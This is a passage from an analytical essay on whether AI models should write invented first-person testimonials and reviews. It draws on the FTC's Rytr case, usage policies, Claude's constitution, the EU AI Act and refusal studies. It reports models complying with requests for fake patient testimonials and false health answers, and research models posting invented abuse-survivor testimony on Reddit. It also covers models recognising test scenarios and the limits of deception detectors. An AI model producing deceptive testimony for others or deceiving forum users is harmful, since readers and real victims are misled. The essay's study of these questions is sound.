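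Whether deception was the tool's main use also depends on whether one counts people or reviews. If 10,000 honest customers had each used Rytr to draft two reviews, more than 99% of its users would have been honest. The 24 heaviest users would still have produced at least 240,000 of the roughly 260,000 reviews, or 92%. The complaint doesn't include the number of light users, so one can't conclude from it that the feature had almost no legitimate use. It does show that Rytr could have limited the harm by capping the number of reviews per account, without affecting honest customers who needed only a few.

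Ferguson's comparison with pencils is the weakest part of his dissent. Someone who writes a false review in pencil has to make up the details herself, such as her dog's shinier coat, whereas Rytr's software made them up for her. Holyoak's example has a similar problem, because a customer who reads that her dog is shedding less may simply agree. The question "Has your dog's shedding changed?" would jog her memory without suggesting the answer.

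Because Rytr settled, no court decided who was right. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal, together with the warning letters, as a shift from policing tools to policing the people who publish fakes. The 2024 rule fits that approach, since it defines a consumer review as something published on a website, which excludes unposted drafts.

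Even the original order would have had a limited effect on the supply of fake reviews. It applied to services "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" review generators, in the FTC's words, and a general chatbot that would write the same dog owner's review on request did not obviously fit that description.

### What developers' policies forbid

Users of general chatbots must instead follow the developers' usage policies, which are conditions of service that cover private individuals and charities as well as businesses. Developers revise these policies often, so a quotation is accurate only for the version it came from.

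Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, was unusually explicit in banning "fake reviews, comments, or media" and the use of "fake personas to falsely attribute content". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a replacement that took effect on 15 September 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

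OpenAI's policy has become more general. Its January 2024 version gave comments and reviews as examples of the "false online engagement" that developers were not allowed to generate. The October 2025 version drops those examples and bans deceit, fraud, spam and impersonation in a short list. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids several misleading activities when the user does them "in order to deceive".

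| Developer and version | Posing as a real person | Invented people | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 (replaced) | Banned without consent or legal right | Banned if they mislead people about where content came from | Banned by name |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Impersonation banned, as is using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic | Not named, but covered by the ban on deceit | Not named, but covered by the ban on deceit |
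| Google, December 2024 | Banned for the living and the dead if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Not named, but covered by the ban on deceptive actions | Not named, but covered by the ban on deceptive actions |

The volunteer who invented the flood survivor would break all three. The Pelkey family's video would probably comply with Google's policy, because it disclosed that AI had made it.

The policies differ more in how they treat honest people who get help with their writing. Anthropic's 2024 text banned "presenting results as human-generated", with no mention of a motive. Read literally, that could cover a real survivor who posted a paragraph Claude had drafted from her notes and didn't mention Claude. Google's ban on claiming that a person alone created something applies only if the user means to deceive, which makes it easier to distinguish her from the volunteer.

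A usage policy binds the user, but a model may still write what the policy forbids. The developer can then restrict the user's account. Under the 2024 policy, for example, Anthropic could slow, suspend or end a violator's access. This is useful in cases like the 39,200 handbag reviews, where the pattern reveals the misuse even if each review looks harmless. It is much less useful against someone who needs only one fabricated testimony, such as a flood survivor's.

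### OpenAI's instructions to its models

Developers also write documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the rule against lying concerns what the assistant tells the user, and it allows fiction and role-play. When the volunteer asks ChatGPT for a made-up survivor's story, ChatGPT doesn't deceive him by writing one, because he knows the survivor doesn't exist. But it might help deceive visitors to the charity's website, who aren't part of the conversation.

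The relevant part of the Model Spec is therefore its guidance on helping with wrongdoing. Under that guidance, models should generally assume that users have good intentions. But if a user reveals a plan to do something illegal or harmful, the model should decline even a request it would normally fulfil. It should decline openly and not quietly hand over a worse draft.

For testimony, this guidance seems to mean that ChatGPT should write a survivor's monologue for a play but refuse someone who says he will pass it off as real to raise money. A request for "a moving paragraph by a flood survivor", with no explanation, falls between these cases. The presumption of good intentions favours writing it, and the volunteer can benefit from that presumption by not mentioning his plans.

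### The EU's transparency duties

The European Union's AI Act relies on disclosure. Its main transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, though generators already on the market got a few extra months to meet the marking requirement. Companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. A spelling checker that corrected the survivor's own paragraph would be exempt, but a model that wrote the paragraph from a few notes probably wouldn't be.

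A mark of this kind revealed that the Uber badge sent to Casey Newton was fake. Such marks help only if someone checks for them, and they are easier to lose in text than in pictures, since anyone can retype or paraphrase a paragraph.

Organisations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes to their audience. The Act defines these as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic video of an invented woman in a real flooded town would probably qualify because it resembles an existing place, even though the woman doesn't resemble an existing person. For openly artistic or fictional works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

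Written testimony gets weaker protection. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The charity could argue that it qualifies for this exception because the volunteer read the survivor's paragraph before posting it and the charity takes responsibility for its website. The exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editor has checked an AI-drafted report on river levels, but here it would excuse the charity from the one disclosure that might have warned readers that the witness was invented.

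Other European laws may still apply. For instance, traders may not submit false consumer reviews to promote their products, whether or not they used AI. As in the United States, that ban protects shoppers better than it protects donors.

### Tests of what models do

The best-known test of whether AI systems will invent patients was published in the *BMJ* in 2024. Bradley Menz and colleagues asked several systems to write blog posts making false claims about cancer, such as that sunscreen causes it, and to include made-up testimonials from patients and doctors.

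GPT-4 through ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro, and Meta's Llama 2 refused only 7 of 150 requests, or about 5%. Claude 2 refused all 130 of its requests. GPT-4 through Microsoft's Copilot refused at first but complied when the researchers tried again 12 weeks later. A refusal rate therefore applies to a particular product at a particular time, and unannounced changes to the product can alter it.

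These figures are also a poor guide to how models handle requests for fabricated testimonials in general. Claude 2 may have refused because the medical claims were dangerous, and might have invented a patient grateful for a treatment that works. To tell whether the false claims or the invented witnesses led to the refusals, the researchers would have had to ask for false claims without witnesses and for invented witnesses to true claims.

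A 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* tested somewhat newer models but has the same limitation, because its chatbots gave false medical information in an authoritative style rather than speaking as patients. Natansh Modi and colleagues set up five models as health chatbots with instructions to give false answers, and 88 of the 100 answers were false. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta complied every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 40% of the time.

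Other research shows that models will write invented first-person testimony, but not how often they refuse. The Zurich team's models wrote such testimony on Reddit, for example, but the archive of their comments contains only what was posted, not any refusals.

There is very little evidence about current models, and no published study seems to have measured how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse to invent testimonials. Models have changed so much since Menz and colleagues' experiments that their 5% figure could be far too low or, for some products, still about right.

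A useful test would vary the purpose of the request while keeping the story the same. Researchers could ask each model for a short story narrated by a flood survivor, for help tidying a real survivor's notes, and for a paragraph by a survivor whom the user admits inventing and plans to present as real. They could also ask for that paragraph without giving a reason. They would need many requests of each kind, since a model that refused none of 50 could still have a true refusal rate of about 6%.

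The results for the unexplained request would be the hardest to interpret, since a model that wrote the paragraph might have been following its developer's instruction to assume good intentions. The researchers would also have to report how often each model refused the novelist and the real survivor, because a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score for refusing fakes.

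## Should a model decline to write first-person testimonials?

If a charity volunteer asks a model for a flood survivor's story and it writes "I carried my son upstairs", people might object that the model lied, because it has no son, or that it helped the volunteer deceive donors. A model can help someone deceive without lying itself, so a rule against the model's own lies may not protect donors.

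### Whether the model lies

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, treats the two complaints separately. It sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, ruling out even white lies such as claiming to love a present. But the standard covers only sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. An assertion is performative, and so exempt, if both parties know that it doesn't directly express the speaker's own views. Claude therefore isn't lying when it plays a character or writes a persuasive essay for a view it doesn't hold.

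The volunteer knows that Claude has no son, so the sentence about carrying him upstairs is performative. If the volunteer sincerely asked Claude whether it had ever been in a flood, answering yes would be a lie.

An invented account counts as a performance only if both speakers know it is invented. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers knew, but software posted the models' replies directly to forum members, who took them for the words of an abuse survivor. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid deceiving "anyone it's interacting with", which seems to include a stranger who receives its reply. It doesn't obviously include a donor who reads a paragraph that the volunteer has copied onto a website. As people let models post and send messages for them, fewer invented accounts will count as performances.

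Some philosophers doubt that a model can lie. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that some language models may meet the first condition, but that nobody can sanction a model in the way the social practice of assertion requires. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe, while *Chatting with Bots* proposes an intermediate category of "proto-assertion". The charity can still lie on its page even if the model can't, because, as Butlin and Viebahn point out, people can use AI to generate assertions on their own behalf.

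Researchers have also looked for signs that a model comes to believe what it says in character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true or false. A prompt alone made the model identify itself as the character every time they asked, but it barely changed how the model internally represented the truth.

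Even after researchers trained the model on 300 answers in character, the probe's scores for the characters' false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from the false end of its scale to the true end. When the researchers presented such a belief as the model's own statement and then challenged it, the model defended it 14% of the time. A more intensive kind of character training moved the scores 12% of the way, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

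A model that writes one paragraph as a flood survivor probably doesn't come to represent the flood as part of its own past. The evidence for this is indirect, because the probe measured beliefs about the world, not about the model's life. Probes can also fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier ones and found that many couldn't detect falsehoods when a model was playing a role. But whether the model is lying doesn't depend on the probe's result, just as an actor who half believed he was Hamlet would still not be lying to the audience.

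### Helping someone else deceive

Askell and colleagues write that Claude's honesty principles "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions". Whether Claude should help someone who is deceiving others depends on its principles about harm. The separation makes sense because a researcher may need a report on manipulation tactics, and a model that treated every false sentence it writes as its own lie couldn't help write a play.

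In their passage on harm, Askell and colleagues advise against producing deceptive "artifacts", including essays and summaries, and against helping people who want to deceive. They also want Claude to weigh harms against benefits. Harm Claude does on instruction generally counts for less than harm it does unprompted, and harm that happens through another person's free choice counts for less than harm Claude causes directly. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Claude should also consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

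A testimonial from an invented flood survivor might cost each donor £20. It also harms real survivors, who didn't consent to it and may never learn why readers doubted them. A model deciding whether to write the testimonial can easily overlook these survivors, because each loses only a little and none of them is in the conversation.

Critics have found fault with this weighing of costs and benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, accepts performative assertion as an exception to honesty but finds the list of costs and benefits "very vague", and admits he has no better method of balancing them. A member of OpenAI's alignment team, writing personally in *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), praises the same list, especially its attention to what is freely available elsewhere. But he would prefer clear rules, because people can debate rules,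 settle on them and follow them even when they disagree.

He also has doubts about one of the constitution's examples of honesty, in which a pet has died of a preventable illness and its owner asks whether he could have done anything differently. The constitution suggests gently answering that hindsight makes things clearer, without saying that nothing could have been done. The critic calls this a lie of omission, which might matter if the owner wanted to know whether the vet had failed him. A model that tidies a real victim's notes could mislead readers in the same way, even if every word it keeps is true. For example, the mother at the shelter might have mentioned that the volunteers offered her a bed across town, and the model might cut that sentence to make her story flow.

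*Anthropic's Claude Constitution*, a blog post, describes a tension between telling Claude to "basically never" lie and telling it to use holistic judgment. For testimonials, the result can be uneven. Claude may not falsely tell a user that it likes his scarf, but whether it may write him a false review of the scarf depends on how it weighs the harms. People live with similar arrangements, such as a speechwriter who is scrupulously truthful at home but has to decide for each client what she is willing to write.

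In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) offer a way to connect the two complaints. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In one of their examples, an accountant lies to the auditors as he promised his boss he would, and the same act is honest towards the boss but dishonest towards the auditors. An honest act can also be part of a larger dishonest one.

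They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone pumps water into a house's cistern without knowing that the water is poisoned. This person is pumping intentionally but isn't intentionally poisoning the household. If a neighbour shouted that the water was poisoned and the person kept pumping, ignorance would no longer be an excuse. By the same reasoning, a model that knows nothing about the volunteer's plans is only writing a paragraph about a flood. Once he explains that donors will take the survivor for a real woman, the model is helping to deceive them. This reasoning assumes that a model can act intentionally, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues themselves think that honesty applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons.

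They also criticise Anthropic for leaving Claude's social role unclear, because what honesty requires of a speaker depends on the role. A novelist may invent whatever she likes, but a ghostwriter owes her client more care. According to Stuff's *If using ChatGPT is cheating what about ghostwriting* (2026), ghostwriting contracts include a warranty that the writer has checked the work for errors and plagiarism. When a user types "write this in my voice", the model may be unable to tell whether he wants a novelist or a ghostwriter.

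### Three policies

A developer could adopt a witness rule, under which the model declines to write an account that someone will present as a real person's if nobody has lived it or adopted it as their own. It could use an evident-use test and have the model judge each request by the purpose shown in the conversation. Or it could rely on publisher responsibility, so that the model writes on request and whoever publishes the text is responsible for it.

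The best argument for the witness rule is that it burdens honest people very little, since anyone who wants to show the public a real person's story can find a real person. The rule also follows from what readers need. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people have to hear one another's utterances as assertions, so anyone who puts words in front of others ought to be asserting them. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, warns that large-scale text generation erodes accountability and obscures who meant what.

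Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but Askell and colleagues think rules make sense when mistakes are very harmful, when judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The last condition fits testimonials well, because a fundraiser who thinks he can persuade a model to invent a refugee's testimony for a good cause will probably try.

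Adoption is the rule's weak point. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) found that people who used AI-generated text often didn't feel that they owned it but still declared themselves its authors. If a busy person can adopt an account by clicking "approve", the rule will allow accounts that nobody has checked against their memory.

Supporters of the evident-use test can reply that the same words serve many purposes. In an example from Askell and colleagues, Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not one who asks how to whittle a knife to kill his sister. The test can also permit a few useful deceptions that the witness rule would block. For example, an editor might want to send her reporters an invented whistleblower's account as a drill, to see whether they ask for a name. The reporters would have to think he was real. But the test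 gives people with bad intentions a reason to hide them.

Publisher responsibility puts the duty on whoever knows most. The charity knows whether the survivor exists and where her words will appear, and it can take them down. Roughly this view prevailed when the US government dropped its order against Rytr. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) support part of it in *The Code Is Not the Law*, arguing that describing Claude as a good person hides where power lies, and that contracts and usage policies are what bind the parties. They note that an Anthropic spokesperson said models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* likewise calls the constitution an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability. Publisher responsibility also gives donors who have lost money someone to complain to, which relying on a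 model's character would not.

Having written none of the words doesn't excuse the volunteer either. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) describe an asymmetry in which people can deserve blame for harmful AI text even where they would deserve little credit for good text. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* disputes the common practice of attributing a chatbot's speech to its owners, on the grounds that people can't make sense of their conversations without attributing the words to the chatbot. That objection is weaker for a paragraph on a website, because readers don't know that a chatbot was involved.

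The publisher's responsibility is a good reason to have laws about publishing fakes, but it doesn't excuse a model that knowingly writes one. A printer who knowingly produces forged tickets is at fault even though the person who sells them is too. Holding the publisher responsible also works badly when the publisher is anonymous, as Trowaway_whistleblow was, and it doesn't help the next real survivor whom readers doubt.

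### Fiction, real victims and hidden purposes

Novelists, playwrights and people who train aid workers all need invented survivors. All three policies let a model write them, since nobody presents a character in a novel as a real witness. But a novelist's paragraph and a fundraiser's can be word for word the same, so any model that writes good fiction will also write false testimony for someone who lies about writing a novel. Sometimes the details of the request reveal the lie. For example, few novels need a 60-word quotation with a first name, an age and a town, but a fundraiser could use one above a "donate" button.

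Genuine victims also need help writing testimonials, and mistaken refusals will most hurt those who find writing hardest. A woman who types "write about my flood, in the first person" can't prove to a model that her house flooded. Demanding proof would treat her as a suspect, but taking her word means that a liar could get the same help. Askell and colleagues accept that risk to a degree, because someone who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That seems right for a single statement, but it is less convincing if the same user later asks for a statement about a second flood under a different name.

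Often a request gives no sign of its purpose. The witness rule handles such requests no better than the evident-use test, because it tells the model to decline accounts that someone "will present" as real, and these requests don't mention how anyone will present the account. Both policies therefore need a default for unexplained requests. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them.

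Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a moving paragraph by a flood survivor and give no reason. Say 900 want it for a story or a class, and 100 plan to pass it off as real. If the model declines, half of the 100 get their paragraph from another tool and half give up. Declining does more good than harm only if

50 × harm of one fake > 900 × value of one honest paragraph

So declining makes sense only if a fake would do more than 18 times as much harm as an honest paragraph does good. That could be true of an accusation against a named person, but it is doubtful for a general story about a flood. The better default is probably to write the paragraph or ask what it is for.

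The exercise counts people, so it misses that a few of them can make most of the requests, as with Rytr's heaviest users. A model usually can't detect this from a single message.

A model may also wrongly assume that a request isn't real. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger, newer models mostly found the scenarios in a well-known test of lying unconvincing. It argues that a model playing a deceptive character in them may have no deceptive intent to detect. A model that mistook a real fundraiser's request for a test might write the refugee testimonial he wanted, treating it as harmless fiction.

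### Other tools and millions of requests

If one model declines, the fundraiser can try another or write the paragraph himself. This is a strong objection to declining when the request is unexplained. If 95 of the 100 deceivers in the example went elsewhere, declining would stop only five fakes. To justify declining, each of those fakes would have to do 180 times as much harm as an honest paragraph does good.

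The availability of other tools matters much less to whether a model should decline when the user admits planning to deceive people. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a fake refugee's testimonial for a fundraising letter, and 990 plan to use it while ten are joking. If 95% of the 990 find another tool, declining still stops about 50 fakes and inconveniences the ten who were joking. Declining is worthwhile unless a fake does less than about a fifth as much harm as a joke does good.

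A single refusal barely affects how far people can trust witnesses, but a model's policy applies to everyone who sends a similar request. In the shelter example, a reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that a fabricator would post should give the real mother's account a 46% chance of being true. If refusals by the main models halved that 5%, the chance that her account is true would rise to 56%. No one has measured whether refusals have an effect that large, and freely available models that people run on their own computers would limit it.

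Mistakes also add up at scale. A model that wrongly turned away one genuine victim in a hundred would turn away 10,000 of every million who asked. This is a reason to refuse only when a request's purpose is clear, and to respond in other ways to the rest.

### Eight requests

| Request | Witness rule | Evident-use test | Publisher responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survivor who narrates a novel | Write | Write | Write |
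| A statement from a real victim's notes | Write, for her to check | Write, adding nothing to the notes | Write; she answers for it |
| A review by an invented customer | Decline if anyone will post it as real | Decline, unless the purpose is plainly harmless, such as testing a shop's fraud filter | Write; the business is liable |
| A placeholder quotation for a web page | Write only an obvious placeholder | Write, marked as a placeholder | Write; the site's owner must replace it |
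| An invented refugee for a fundraising letter | Decline | Decline | Write; the charity answers to donors |
| A labelled composite case study | Write, with the label in the text | Write, if the label is clear and the interviews are real | Write; the publisher must keep the label |
| A quotation for a named living person to approve | Write as a draft, with no invented experiences | Write, unless the person seems unlikely to see it | Write; whoever releases it must get approval |
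| A eulogy in a dead person's voice | Write, if mourners will know who wrote it | Write for a funeral; decline for a dispute over a will | Write; the family answers for it |

The policies openly conflict only in the cases of the customer and the refugee. In most of the other cases, the answer depends on a detail that the model can ask about or include in the text.

A web designer who asks for a placeholder testimonial usually wants to see how a page will look. Either "This kettle changed my life – Jane, Leeds" or "[Customer quotation, about 20 words]" would show that, but the second is unlikely to be left on a live page by mistake.

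Press officers routinely draft quotations for busy people. A chief executive can make "I'm delighted with these results" her own by approving it, but not "I stood in the flooded warehouse and wept" if she was in Geneva that day. A model can draft her opinions for approval, but it should ask her office for the details of anything she is supposed to have seen.

A eulogy line such as "You all know I never could park" deceives nobody at a funeral, because everyone there knows the man is dead and a relative wrote the joke. The witness rule might be too lenient elsewhere, since it would allow a clearly labelled speech to a judge like the one at Horcasitas's sentencing, even though the appeals court said no disclaimer could cure that speech. The evident-use test handles that case better because it takes account of what the listener has to decide.

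### Responses short of refusal

Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider alternatives before refusing outright. Like OpenAI, they also want their model to be open about any part of a task that it won't do. They call this being a "transparent conscientious objector", meaning that Claude says it isn't helping but needn't always say why. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) finds the treatment of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

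Asking for the facts is often the most useful alternative. The model might reply, "What time did the water come in, and who was with you?" This protects the link between the event and the words, and restores a little of the difference in effort that used to separate honest witnesses from liars. The volunteer can still make up the answers or get them from another model, perhaps in a minute. The question doesn't accuse anybody, so it puts almost no burden on a real survivor, although someone who finds the memory painful should be able to skip parts of it.

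Leaving blanks is better when the user has given some facts but not enough. The model could write, "The water came over the sill at [time]. I went back for [who?]." This keeps a genuine witness from approving a vivid detail that she never reported and may later think she remembers, and it also protects people who read her statement. A liar can fill the blanks in seconds, but he has to supply the false details himself.

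Writing in the third person suits a charity that has facts about the flood but no survivor willing to speak. The charity can support a claim like "Water entered 40 homes, and some families carried children upstairs", and a reporter can check it. The claim doesn't rely on a witness's authority. Changing the grammar isn't enough, because "Maria, 34, carried her son upstairs" is just as false if there is no Maria. The change is also easy to undo, since any model can turn the paragraph back into the first person and the request looks like ordinary editing.

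Marking the text as fictional protects readers only while the mark stays on. The volunteer can delete a line at the top in a second. Setting the story in an imaginary town that the narrator mentions twice would make the mark a little harder to remove, though he could still replace the name. A mark is more useful for preventing accidental misuse. If an honest trainer asks for a survivor's story to use in a class and saves it in the charity's shared folder, a colleague looking for appeal material a year later would see the mark and know not to use the story.
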